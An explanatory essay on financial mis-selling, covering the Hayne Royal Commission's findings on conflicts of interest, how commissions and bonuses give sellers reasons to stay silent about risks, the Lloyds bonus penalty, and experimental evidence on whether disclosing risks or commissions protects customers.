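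In September 2018 the Commission held two weeks of hearings on insurance, including hawking, the Australian term for selling to people who have made no enquiry. The law had long banned hawking company shares and, in general, other financial products, but with exceptions. Funeral expenses policies were not financial products under the legal definition.

Hayne objected to hawking, the unsolicited selling of financial products, because it leaves people poorly placed to judge an offer even when the seller is honest. A pensioner might get an unexpected call telling her that a small weekly payment will spare her children the cost of her funeral. She has not compared policies or thought about whether she needs one, does not know to ask what happens if she stops paying, and cannot check what the caller tells her. Hayne added that in the cases he heard, the seller was too often at least unscrupulous.

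Someone who comes in to open a bank account is no better prepared for a conversation about superannuation than someone who gets a call at home. Hayne therefore wanted the ban on unsolicited selling to cover any product the customer had not come to discuss. A borrower who learned about PPI at the lender's desk was similarly unprepared.

Banks also approached customers to offer them higher credit card limits. They checked whether the customer could probably keep up the repayments, but tended not to ask what the credit was for, which the law also required.

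Sales commissions made this worse for insurance, because the ban on conflicted remuneration did not cover many insurance products. A seller could still earn commission on an exempt policy after the law had banned it on new investment funds.

### Can a conflict of interest be managed?

Australian law required firms to "manage" conflicts of interest. Hayne thought they seldom can, because "self-interest will almost always trump duty". The adviser and his firm earn nothing if the client's best choice is to buy nothing. Even when the client should buy something, the adviser can usually persuade himself that a product is good enough, and so stops looking for the best one.

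According to Broker Daily's *Best interests duty for financial advisers flawed*, Hayne was not surprised by ASIC's figures on in-house products and took them as evidence that the premise of the 2013 reforms was wrong. Advisers had a duty to act in their clients' best interests but still had conflicts of interest, and most of the money went into the products those conflicts favoured. He had reached much the same view in his interim report. Money Management's *RC interim report shames dishonest and greedy industry* quotes him as doubting that advisers would put the client first merely because the law required it.

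The evidence supports the claim that a duty to put the client first often fails when the adviser or his employer earns more by neglecting it, but not that it "almost always" fails. By Wootton's figures, 51 of the 200 files met the standard, although their advisers all worked for groups that profited from the recommendation. The share of clients' money that went into in-house products ranged from 31 to 88 per cent across the ten businesses, so firms facing the same conflict behaved very differently. Hayne's case studies cannot show how often interest overrides duty, because he chose them to illustrate misconduct.

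Hayne did not fully act on his own argument. An adviser whose employer makes the products has a conflict much like that of an adviser on commission, so the obvious remedy would be to stop one group from both making products and advising on them. But King & Wood Mallesons' *Financial services royal commission deep dive* notes that none of his recommendations directly aimed to limit vertical integration. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Institutional Structures* (2019) found few structural measures among them. Most of the recommendations concerned how firms behave or the terms of particular products.

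There were good reasons not to force a separation. AMP's acting head argued that a large group can spread the fixed costs of an advice network, which makes advice more affordable, and Hayne's terms of reference obliged him to consider cost and access. Large firms are also better able to compensate customers. In mid-2017, 39 Australian financial firms had failed to pay ombudsman awards to 218 customers, and half of the firms were planners or advisers, mostly small or medium-sized. The banks were already leaving the business. ANZ, for example, had agreed in 2017 to sell its pensions business and several of its advice firms.

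These are arguments for managing a conflict, which Hayne had said rarely works. His recommendations make more sense as a rule to remove conflicts where the cost is reasonable. He applied it strictly to commissions and to the trustees who run superannuation funds, whom he wanted to bar from any other role. For advisers who belong to a group that makes financial products, he relied on the existing duty and proposed that they explain to each client in writing why they are not independent. That remedy depends on disclosure, the subject of a paper Sunita Sah had written for the Commission.

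### Weak enforcement and other causes

Hayne also accepted that firms broke the law because they expected to get away with it. ASIC announced in April 2015 that it was investigating fees for no service and would consider every option, including enforcement, but for the next three years it concentrated on getting clients their money back. A few days before the Commission's hearings on the subject began, ASIC accepted undertakings from ANZ and Commonwealth Bank in which the banks conceded only that its concerns were "reasonably held". It appears not to have considered the criminal law until August 2018, when a witness was asked about it at the hearings.

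When firms did go to court, the penalties could be small. In March 2018, about nine years after Storm Financial failed, a court fined its two directors A$70,000 each and barred them from managing companies for seven years.

If the worst outcome is repaying the money some years later, a firm loses little by taking it. British banks made a similar calculation over PPI. Weak enforcement explains why the fees went on for so long, but firms charged them in the first place for the income. Stricter enforcement would still have reduced misconduct, even if pay had stayed the same.

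Pay and enforcement do not fully explain the misconduct. ASIC, which had worried about financial advice since the 1990s, blamed conflicts of interest over ownership and pay, but also incompetent advisers and weak regulation. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Royal Commission Final Report executive summary* (2019) highlights Hayne's finding that culture, governance and pay were at the heart of much of the misconduct. Some banks also overcharged customers through administrative errors, which bonus reform would not have fixed. Hayne largely accepted the explanation of ANZ's chief executive, who blamed these errors on the number and complexity of the products and the lack of anyone responsible for a product from design to repair.

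### What he recommended on pay

The Royal Commission went furthest on commissions. It called for the law to change in these ways:

- Parliament should end grandfathered commissions as soon as reasonably practicable.
- ASIC should consider lowering the cap on life insurance commissions, and eventually reduce it to zero unless someone could clearly justify keeping them.
- A government review, due by the end of 2022 at the latest, should ask whether any remaining exception to the ban was still justified.
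- Borrowers, rather than lenders, should pay mortgage brokers. Lenders would first stop paying trail commission on new loans, then all other commission, over two or three years. Brokers would also owe borrowers a duty to act in their best interests.
- ASIC should cap the commission that car dealers earn on insurance sold with a vehicle. Most insurance sold alongside another product would also be subject to a delay before the sale, as the British Competition Commission had required for PPI.

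Under the commission's recommendations, ongoing advice fees would lapse unless the client renewed them every year, knowing what she would get and what it would cost. Nobody could take the fees from her account without her written permission.

Hayne was more cautious about salaried staff. He recommended that the prudential regulator limit the use of financial measures in long-term bonuses and ensure that firms can take back bonuses already paid. He also recommended that banks carry out the proposals of the Sedgwick Review, an earlier inquiry into pay, and that every financial firm review the pay of its front-line staff at least once a year, considering how they sell as well as how much. He did not propose a general ban on sales bonuses for those staff, although he had written that incentive schemes across the industry measured sales and profit but not compliance with the law.

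## How does sales pay change what a seller says about risk?

Because Hayne hand-picked his cases, they could not show how often pay leads sellers to neglect their customers. A fairer test is to work out what a seller gains by keeping quiet about a risk, and then compare how sellers behave under different kinds of pay.

### What a warning costs the seller

A risk warning makes some customers change their minds, and each of them costs the seller his pay for that sale. He gains by leaving the warning out when

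pay from the sale × fall in the chance of purchase > expected penalty

The expected penalty is what he would lose if someone caught him, multiplied by the chance of that happening.

Suppose a clerk earns £20 for each insurance policy he sells. Six in ten customers buy if he keeps quiet about the exclusions, and four in ten buy if he explains them. Silence raises the chance of a sale by 20 percentage points, so it earns him an extra £4 per customer on average. If one silence in 50 leads to a £300 penalty for him, the expected penalty is £6 per customer, so even an entirely selfish clerk would explain the exclusions.

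His employer then adds a £300 bonus for selling 50 policies in a month. On the last afternoon he has sold 49 and one more customer is waiting. That sale would earn him £320, so staying silent about the risk is worth £64 to him. That is more than ten times the expected penalty, though nothing about the customer or the policy has changed since the start of the month.

The bonus also affects earlier conversations, because any of them might decide whether the clerk earns it. The table shows how much more the clerk can expect to earn by not warning one customer about the risk, assuming they warn every later customer.

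| Clerk's position | Chance that this sale decides the bonus | Value of silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target already met, or out of reach | 0% | £4 |
| One sale short, five customers left | 13% | £12 |
| Three sales short, five customers left | 35% | £25 |
| One sale short, one customer left | 100% | £64 |

A manager who looks only at the clerk's average bonus won't see that the temptation to skip the warning is small for most of the month but very large with a few customers. Plenty of clerks would give the warning however much pay they lost, so the calculation shows the size of the incentive, not how a particular clerk would respond to it.

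### Penalties that come too late

The £6 penalty applies only if the clerk is still at the firm when someone finds out. A customer with payment protection insurance might discover an exclusion only when she fell ill, years after the sale. If four in ten clerks are still there by then, the expected penalty drops to £2.40, and a clerk earns more on average by staying silent, even on the flat £20 commission. He is also less likely to be caught, because it is hard to prove what he said in an old, unrecorded conversation. Similarly, few customers had reason to complain about hedges until interest rates collapsed, or about minibonds until Lehman failed.

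Firms can delay a bonus or reclaim it later, which is called clawback, but the delay is usually short. Lloyds TSB paid its advisers in August for meeting their targets from April to June, though the life insurance they sold might run for ten years.

### Why a firm puts up with bad advice

Mis-selling also costs the firm money in fines, compensation and lost reputation, yet the firm may not pay for honest advice. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) uses a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, one employee, the agent, has to find customers and then advise them. The product suits some customers and harms others, and the agent can tell only imperfectly which kind he is talking to. He earns a salary, plus a commission if he makes a sale, but he loses both if an unsuitable sale comes to light.

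He recommends the product to anyone whose chance of being suited to it is at or above a cut-off, q, which satisfies

b / w = c(1 − q) / (1 − c(1 − q))

Here w is the salary, b is the commission and c is the chance that an unsuitable sale comes to light. With a salary of £1,000, a commission of £250 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, q is 60 per cent, so the seller recommends the product only to people with at least a 60 per cent chance of being suited to it. If the chance of detection drops to 25 per cent, q falls to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent detection or less, the seller recommends the product to everyone.

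A higher salary makes a seller more careful because he has more to lose. But if he sells nothing, the firm cannot tell whether he honestly turned a customer away or never looked for one, and a high salary with a low commission gives him little reason to look. To make him search for customers and also turn away unsuitable ones, the firm has to raise the salary and the commission together, and accepting some bad advice soon costs less than the extra pay.

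In the model, the firm therefore does best to allow some sales on which it expects to lose money after fines and compensation. An owner who advised her own customers would refuse those sales. So a bank's losses from mis-selling do not prove that it tried to prevent it. The standard of advice rises if penalties are heavier or detection is better, and falls if customers are hard to find, because the firm then has to pay steeper commission.

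Inderst and Ottaviani treat this as a case of a general problem that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. If a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for those parts draws effort away from the others. A bank, for example, can count the policies its staff sell but has no count of the warnings they give. In such jobs, a plain salary may work better than a bonus.

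The model fits payment protection insurance less well. In the model, customers know roughly how carefully the firm's agents choose whom to sell to, and will pay less if they expect bad advice. Mrs Plevin could not make that adjustment, because she did not know that most of her premium was commission. Lenders also did not have to pay anyone to search for buyers, because the borrower was already there for a loan. Inderst and Ottaviani find that a firm can get good advice more cheaply when its advisers do not have to find their own customers. Some lenders paid steep bonuses on the insurance anyway, so they were probably paying for persuasion.

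Commission can improve advice. *Misselling (financial) products* (Inderst, 2010) analyses an agent who earns commission but may lose his job. Up to a limit, the standard of advice rises with the commission, presumably because a well-paid job is worth keeping. Higher commission has this effect only if the firm notices bad advice and dismisses people for it.

### What British firms rewarded

The Financial Services Authority reviewed how 22 firms paid sales staff and their managers between September 2010 and September 2011. Twenty had schemes with features that increased the risk of mis-selling, and in six the risk was significant. Eleven firms were not managing the risk properly.

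The Authority was most worried about schemes in which one extra sale could bring a disproportionate reward. One type is the retrospective accelerator, where passing a target raises the rate of pay on every sale in the period, including those already made. If the invented clerk's rate doubles from £20 to £40 when he reaches 50 sales, he earns £980 for 49 sales and £2,000 for 50. The fiftieth sale therefore adds £1,020 to his pay, and staying silent about the risk adds £204 to his expected pay. One of the 22 firms had a version that could multiply a month's bonuses by up to eight if staff sold enough protection products, such as life insurance. The Authority thought it very unlikely that any firm could control the risk from an accelerator of this kind.

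Other firms used different methods:

- One held a race in which the first 21 people to reach a sales target earned up to £10,000.
- One reviewed basic salaries every quarter, and the top band earned more than three times as much as the bottom band. An adviser who was about to have his pay cut rushed through six sales in the last few days of a quarter.
- One lender, which the Authority had come across in its earlier work on payment protection insurance, offered bonuses of up to 100 per cent of basic salary for selling loans and the insurance. Staff got nothing unless at least half of their customers bought the insurance.

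The lender's quota was especially harmful, because some of those borrowers were bound to be people whom the policy did not cover.

The Authority also heard a recorded call in which sales staff agreed to overcharge a customer. "This is going to make my target," one of them said. Such direct evidence of motive is rare because most face-to-face sales were not recorded.

Firms said they also rewarded good conduct, but the penalties for bad conduct were often weak. One firm doubled the monthly bonus of anyone who made no more than one mistake, and it gave the same weight to withholding key information as to getting a customer's name wrong. At another firm, one person still earned £40,000 after the firm clawed back £19,000. That firm could not show that it was properly tracking why customers cancelled.

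### The Lloyds penalty

The Authority referred one of the 22 firms for enforcement, and the FCA later confirmed that it was Lloyds Banking Group. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) fined two of the group's banks, Lloyds TSB and Bank of Scotland (which also traded as Halifax), £28 million. The notice covers January 2010 to March 2012, when the group had about 1,900 branch advisers recommending insurance and investments.

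The table shows the monthly bonus of an adviser in the middle of the pay scale, who earned a basic salary of about £2,800 a month.

| Sales as a share of target | Lloyds TSB | Halifax, early 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | £0 | £0 |
| 96% | £0 | £170 |
| 99% | £0 | £680 |
| 100% | £420 | £850 |
| 102% | £477 | £907 |

At Lloyds TSB, the sale that took an adviser to 100 per cent of target could also trigger an extra quarterly bonus, bringing the reward to £980. The bank called this the "champagne bonus" in its own guidance. Halifax paid advisers £170 for each percentage point between 95 and 100 and about £28 for each point after that, so they had most to gain from the last few sales before they reached the target.

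Lloyds TSB could also cut salaries. From January 2011, an adviser who stayed below 90 per cent of target for nine months could drop a pay tier, and 139 advisers, about 14 per cent, did that year. In the middle of the scale, this cut basic pay from £33,706 to £25,927 for at least nine months, a loss of about £5,800. If a single sale would prevent the demotion and a risk warning would cut the chance of that sale by 20 percentage points, withholding the warning would be worth more than £1,100 to the adviser on average. The lower tier's lower bonus targets would make up some of the loss. The bank had dropped an earlier, harsher form of automatic demotion in 2004, after a review of whether it was treating customers fairly.

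Advisers earned more points towards their targets for some sales than for others. Lloyds TSB gave life insurance points in proportion to the length of the policy, so a 20-year policy earned twice as many as a ten-year one with the same yearly premium. For each pound of premium, Halifax gave 23 times as many points for protection as for a regular investment plan. Prizes included £1,000 for meeting a month's targets, and a Christmas hamper or wine for the top sellers who had sold at least 50 products in the quarter.

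The main safeguard was a score called the risk gateway, which advisers had to pass to get a bonus. It combined ten measures, including the number of products sold, so an adviser could make up for bad marks for advice by selling more. At Lloyds TSB, 229 advisers received a bonus even though every sale of theirs that the bank had checked was unsuitable or potentially unsuitable. Often the bank had checked only one sale per adviser.

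The FCA fined the banks for poor controls and made no finding about how many customers they had mis-sold to. It did report a projection that 14 per cent of files would prove unsuitable, based on early results from a review of 420 of the highest-risk advisers. Nobody had reviewed a matching group of advisers on flat pay, so it is unclear how much of the 14 per cent was due to bonuses.

A smaller check at Halifax is more informative. The bank looked at 31 advisers who were about to drop a salary tier in May 2011 but avoided it with better sales in June. It found worrying sales by four of them, including policies they had sold to themselves, their relatives and branch staff. One adviser was close to demotion and owed the bank nearly £5,000 in advance bonuses. In the last week of the quarter, he sold himself and his wife life and critical illness cover that they apparently could not afford. He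 knew the product, and no salesman had misled him. Four advisers is a small number, but the timing and choice of customers are hard to explain by anything except pay.

### Advisers who did not know they were being tested

Regulators usually examine sales at firms they already have doubts about. Researchers can avoid this selection bias by sending people to pose as customers. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors with different invented portfolios to financial advisers. The advisers worked in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012).

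Some auditors presented a portfolio that chased returns, meaning the client had bought whatever had recently gone up. Advisers who earn money when people move between funds profit from such clients. Other auditors presented portfolios with a lot of their employer's shares, or with cheap index funds, which track the market and pay advisers very little. An adviser acting purely for the client would discourage chasing returns and holding so much of an employer's stock, and would leave the index funds alone.

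The advisers did little to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned them money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client arrived with a diversified, low-fee portfolio. The client's ignorance therefore cannot explain the advice.

However, the researchers varied the client's portfolio, not the adviser's pay. An adviser who believes that a good manager can beat the market would recommend an active fund whether or not he earned more from it.

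*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) reports a series of field experiments on life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable, strictly dominated products that paid them high commissions. A product is strictly dominated if the customer could have bought another that was at least as good in every respect and better in some. Recommending one is stronger evidence of bad advice than a poor result from a risky fund, because no customer's tastes or attitude to risk can justify buying it.

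The agents also went along with what customers already believed, even when it was wrong. Sellers on commission have a reason to do this, because correcting a customer may lose the sale. Anagol and colleagues surveyed the agents afterwards and concluded that limited product knowledge was also to blame for the poor advice. But limited knowledge does not explain why, when a new rule made agents reveal their commission on one product, they switched to recommending others that also paid well but were outside the rule.

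### Other explanations

Some products were bad for many customers regardless of what the seller said. Head office set the exclusions and single premiums of payment protection insurance, and the FCA counted product design among the causes of the interest-rate hedging scandal. The motive was still money, but it was the firm's profit rather than the seller's pay. A clerk on a flat salary who read out an approved script could still have sold a policy that would never pay out.

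Complexity and low financial literacy made it easier to leave things out. The invented clerk gains nothing by staying silent about exclusions a customer already knows, because hearing them again doesn't make that customer less likely to buy. But many of the facts that sellers left out were simple, such as a policy's exclusion of self-employed people from cover for loss of work. And not all the customers were uneducated, as Mrs Plevin's case shows.

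Sellers may also have believed what they said. Several bank staff in Hong Kong wrongly thought that the regulator had approved the minibonds. But sincere mistakes would sometimes have lowered a seller's pay, and the errors that researchers and regulators found mostly raised it. Pay also affects what sellers believe. Firms decide what to teach their staff, and someone who doubts the product will probably sell less of it and may leave.

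There is strong evidence that poor supervision contributed to mis-selling. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *GC12/11 Risks to consumers from financial incentives* (2012) attributed widespread mis-selling to both badly aligned incentives and poor managerial oversight. Regulators were also slow. The FCA says its predecessor found the hedge problem harder to spot because most of the loans sold alongside the hedges were outside its control. But supervision only limits how much a seller can get away with, and a seller who gains nothing from a bad sale needs less supervision.

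The remaining explanation is hindsight. Sales that looked reasonable in 2007 looked reckless once Lehman had failed and interest rates had collapsed, and customers who lost money may remember fewer warnings than they received. This makes complaints about hedges and minibonds harder to judge, but it does not affect the researchers' studies, which judged each recommendation against the customer's position at the time. The exclusions in payment protection policies were also there on the day of the sale. Rising markets can have the opposite effect and make bad sales look harmless. The FCA thought that unsuitable investments sold by Lloyds might have cost customers little, because share prices had since gone up.

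### How much of the problem was pay?

No study gives the share of mis-selling that pay caused, and such a figure would probably mean little, because each cause has an effect only when the others are present. The clerk gains nothing by staying silent if he earns nothing from the sale or if the customer already knows the risk. If his employer recorded conversations and caught one silence in four, the expected penalty would be £75, more than the £64 he could gain with the bonus at stake. Any one of these changes would remove his incentive to stay silent, so the whole problem could be attributed to each cause.

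These cases don't show what would happen if only pay changed. Halifax altered its bonus scheme in October 2010, which might have allowed a comparison, but the FCA's notice doesn't give rates of unsuitable sales before and after the change. At Lloyds TSB, sales of protection rose by 65 per cent and sales of investments fell by 54 per cent while the scheme favoured protection. But the bank had also become warier of selling investments, and customers wanted fewer of them after the financial crisis, so bonuses alone don't explain the shift. Hong Kong's legislators also had no comparison between sellers who were paid differently.

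The strongest evidence is about which product a seller recommends. In Boston and in India, bad advice usually favoured the adviser, and the Indian agents changed which products they recommended to keep their high commissions. There is reasonable evidence, though only from a few British firms, that a bonus threshold or the threat of demotion leads some staff to make sales they should not. Much less is known about how often sellers on commission leave out warnings that salaried colleagues would have given, because firms seldom recorded what either said.

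Pay was probably a major cause of the failures in selling payment protection insurance, where commissions were very high and some staff had quotas they could hardly meet honestly. It explains less of the minibond sales, because the banks paid no special bonus for Lehman products and some staff misunderstood what the regulator had approved.

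## Does disclosing a risk or a commission protect the customer?

Sellers who earned more by staying quiet about a risk usually still had to give the customer a document describing it, and regulators relied on that document to protect her. Many regulators also require sellers to disclose their commission, on the theory that a customer who knows about it will be more cautious.

A customer who reads about a product's risks has to work out what they could cost her, while a customer who is told about a commission has to guess how far it has distorted the advice and how much to allow for that. Researchers have tested how well people do each of these.

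### Choosing with the facts in hand

*Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian regulator ASIC and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), collects much of the evidence on risk disclosure, drawing on a decade of cases from four countries. ASIC (2019) announced that it was time to "call time" on disclosure as the default protection for consumers, even though it uses disclosure every day.

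One weakness of disclosure is that many people do not read the documents. Australia's insurance trade body surveyed customers who knew the documents existed. Only 47 per cent said they had read all of the long product statement, even quickly, and 69 per cent said the same of the short fact sheet. People tend to overstate how much they read in such surveys, so the true figures are probably lower.

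Reading the disclosure documents does not solve the problem, though. Researchers at Monash University gave 406 Australians the documents for home contents policies and asked them to choose one. Nobody was selling to them, and one policy was objectively the best. Some people got the full product statement and others a two-page fact sheet. Only 41 per cent of those with the fact sheet chose the best policy, no better than those with the full statement. In some groups, up to 42 per cent chose the worst policy.

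The AFM ran a similar test in 2016, in which 384 Dutch investors divided their money among three bonds. One bond paid at least as much as the others and had no higher costs or risks. Of those who read a four-page summary of the prospectus, 24 per cent put everything into the best bond. The share was 34 per cent among those who read a differently designed three-page document and 31 per cent among those who read both.

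So the design of a document matters, and an extra document does not necessarily help. ASIC and AFM stress that two thirds of the investors with the better document still put some money into inferior bonds. This slightly overstates the failure, because a careful investor who has correctly identified the best bond may still split her money among three borrowers in case one goes bankrupt. The Monash result is harder to excuse, because customers don't need three policies on the same furniture.

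Pete Lunn and colleagues, whose work the two regulators cite, found that people become strikingly bad at telling good deals from bad ones when they must weigh more than two or three features. Highly numerate and educated people did only slightly better. A borrower who was offered payment protection insurance had to weigh at least five features.

### Warnings

Being able to recite a warning seems to be a poor guide to whether people act on it. Dutch lenders must include the sentence "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" in their credit advertisements. In 2009 the AFM declared the warning a success because more than 80 per cent of the population could recite it within six months. By 2016 it had tested the warning's effect on behaviour and found no change in how often people clicked on advertisements, how they browsed or what they chose when asking for a quote. The AFM could not rule out a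 slower effect.

Some warnings fail because the customer already knows the information in them. Researchers working for ASIC interviewed 30 people who had taken out expensive small loans or leased household goods. Most understood the cost and knew the alternatives, but needed the money immediately.

Some disclosures leave customers with a false impression. Australian financial advisers must tell customers when their advice does not consider the customer's circumstances. Only 41 per cent of the people ASIC tested understood this, and 38 per cent wrongly thought the adviser had a duty to consider their finances. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority added compulsory risk warnings to financial firms' promotional tweets in simulated social media feeds. The warnings made people less likely to look for more information, less able to understand the risks, and more likely to choose unsuitable products.

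Blunt warnings have worked better. In an American experiment, the standard disclaimer on mutual fund advertisements had no effect on the returns people expected. A stronger version, saying that funds with good records tend to fall back and underperform, did affect investors who knew little about the subject. Knowledgeable investors ignored it, perhaps because they were overconfident.

Some US cardholders learned from their credit card statements that their minimum payments would never clear the debt, and how much they would have to pay to clear it in three years. They increased their payments by $24 a month. Cardholders who received the standard warning, along with the payment needed to clear their debt in three years, increased theirs by only $4. A message about the reader's own debt seems to have worked better than a general one, though the groups may have differed from the start because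 the rules determined who received which warning.

These results fit a proposal Godwin made in *The Lehman Minibonds Crisis in Hong Kong* (2009) in response to the plain-language minibond prospectuses. He wanted risk warnings to stand apart from other information, show how the risk arises and how it relates to the reader's own situation, and use words that are both ordinary and stark. He drafted a one-page statement along these lines but acknowledged that nobody had tested it.

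### The argument over mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandated disclosure fails and that better drafting cannot fix it. A sound choice about a complex product depends on many facts. If the regulator leaves some out to keep the document short, it may omit the one that would have changed the customer's mind, but if it includes them all, the customer has to understand, remember and weigh them. ASIC and AFM rely on this argument.

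The swaps that British banks sold to small firms show how hard it is to disclose a risk clearly. A one-page summary that explains only the fixed rate is easy to read but useless to an owner who later wants to end the swap early. Simpler words do not make the break cost, which is the charge for ending it early, much easier to understand.

Critics add that firms control how customers see the information. Australian payday lenders had to display a warning on their websites. Some put it at the bottom of the page, below where borrowers could apply, and others showed it only after borrowers had entered their contact details. A signed disclosure can also help the firm more than the customer, as British hedge buyers and Hong Kong minibond investors found when they complained.

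Defenders of disclosure reply that it narrows the gap between informed and uninformed people, which improves markets as a whole. ASIC and the AFM partly agree. They regard disclosure as insufficient but still necessary, because journalists, competitors and intermediaries read documents that customers ignore, regulators use them to police markets, and a customer may need one later as evidence in a dispute. Mrs Plevin, for example, could not have argued that a 71.8 per cent commission was unfair if nobody had revealed the figure.

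Disclosure is also cheap, so if a better-designed page moves ten more investors in a hundred to the best bond, regulators should require it, even though most people's choices stay the same. The critics' case is much stronger against letting the page replace other duties, such as asking whether the product suits the customer. A regulator can accept both arguments by requiring the page but refusing to treat it as a defence.

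### Six jars of coins

The theory of disclosure is simpler for commissions. A customer who learns that her adviser profits from the sale should trust his advice less and so choose better. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported an experiment that suggested the opposite. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full results.

The researchers split 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into estimators and advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

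Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. Advisers also recorded their honest estimates in private and earned a bonus if these were accurate, so the researchers could measure how much the advisers had exaggerated in their suggestions.

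The table shows the averages per jar. The true average value was $18.16.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
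| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led conflicted advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators partly allowed for the warning, so their guesses rose by only $1.33, but the guesses became less accurate and the estimators earned less. The increase in the advisers' exaggeration is the firmer result, because the estimators' loss of pay fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance and the rise in their guesses could easily be chance.

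Most people in the experiment undervalued the jars, so inflated advice pulled the average guess towards the truth, and an estimator who sensibly marked down a biased suggestion could end up further from the right answer. The estimators who had been warned were almost exactly right on average, but their individual guesses were further out because they were more scattered.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and a more familiar subject, the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and the adviser could also see tax valuations and the prices of similar homes. When the researchers required disclosure, the adviser had to copy by hand a sentence stating how he was paid.

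Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Estimators cut about $11,000 from the undisclosed advice and $26,000 from the disclosed advice. Disclosure therefore increased their discount by about $15,000, but it raised the advice by $19,000. Estimators' pay fell by more than a third, from $1.37 a house without disclosure to 87 cents with it, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

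Sunita Sah, a management professor at Cornell University, later repeated the house-price experiment with slight changes and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Taken alone, however, her results gave little or no evidence that disclosure made the people receiving the advice less accurate.

### Why people allow too little for bias

The people in these experiments knew they should be wary but did not know how wary to be. Cain describes a test of how hard this is to judge, which asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. Before each question, they saw a figure that was 50 per cent too high or 50 per cent too low. Some were also told that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The misleading figures strongly skewed their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

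People also give weight to advice in general when they have reason to doubt it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets. People moved their estimates 48 per cent of the way towards the adviser's when the adviser's description suggested good advice, and 32 per cent when it suggested poor advice. At the lower rate, a saver who thinks an investment is worth £100 and hears £200 from an adviser she has reason to doubt would end up at about £132.

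Outside the laboratory, customers also have trouble telling whether advice is good. ASIC followed 64 people aged between 50 and 69 who went to an adviser about retirement. Of these, 86 per cent thought the advice was good, but ASIC's assessors rated only 3 per cent of it good. Australian advisers have to disclose their payments and benefits in a written statement, so most of these people had that information.

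Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the customer to discount his advice may exaggerate it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about exaggerating because he has warned her, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The experiments do not show how much each contributed.

It is hard to know how far this applies to real salespeople, because the students were playing a short game for a few dollars, with no licence or reputation to lose. Sah and Feiler (2020) also point out that much of this research treats a conflict of interest and bad advice as the same thing. Many practitioners argue that advisers with a conflict usually still give honest advice. Disclosure harms a customer if it makes her reject good advice.

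### The pressure to go along

Disclosing a commission can also increase the pressure on a customer to take the advice, even as she rightly trusts it less. If she refuses after hearing that her adviser will earn a fee from the sale, he may think she is accusing him of dishonesty, and she knows that her refusal will cost him money. Sah (2023) calls this the burden of disclosure in *The paradox of disclosure*.

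In other cases, disclosure makes people trust the adviser more, because he seems candid. Either reaction makes a sale more likely. Customers who have used the same bank branch for decades could feel a strong wish to avoid offending a familiar clerk.

Firstlinks' *Royal Commission report nails adviser conflicts of interest* summarises Sah's paper for the Hayne Commission. She said that clients feel less pressure if they do not have to tell the adviser what they decided. This is difficult in financial planning because the adviser often carries out the plan too. A notice from someone other than the adviser should therefore put less pressure on the customer, as should a pause that lets her decide at home. Sah also found that disclosure works better if it comes before the advice, or at least at the top of the page.

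Her paper also considers the usual alternatives. Teaching advisers about bias helps them notice it in their colleagues but does not reduce their own. Small fines are too weak a deterrent. She thought it better to remove the incentive. When institutions restricted drug companies' contact with doctors, the doctors prescribed fewer expensive branded drugs and more of the cheaper generics.

### When disclosure changes the seller

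Disclosure can still help customers if sellers change their behaviour to avoid having something to disclose. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, cites earlier research which found that the benefits of disclosure come more from changes in the behaviour of those disclosing than from anything the recipients do.

*Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments, with real money at stake, in which advisers could avoid a conflict of interest. Both compulsory and voluntary disclosure can deter advisers from accepting conflicts, because those without any can advertise that fact. An independent financial adviser can win customers this way, but a bank clerk paid by the sale cannot, because the bank decides how he is paid.

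The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. In Sah's experiments, disclosure reduced bias where advisers believed that clients should come first, and increased it where they believed everyone looked after their own interests. People with long professional training tended to become less biased when they disclosed, whereas research participants playing the part of advisers tended to become more so. Trained advisers may therefore not behave like the students in the coin-jar experiment, but this is less reassuring about salespeople whose employers ranked them by volume.

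American laws that make public what drug companies pay doctors test disclosure outside the laboratory, and *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises mixed results. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but they cut back on generic drugs as well as branded ones, so it is unclear whether patients gained. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, the amounts fell for doctors who took less than $100 and rose for those who took more. Publicity may have embarrassed only the doctors who had the least to lose by stopping.

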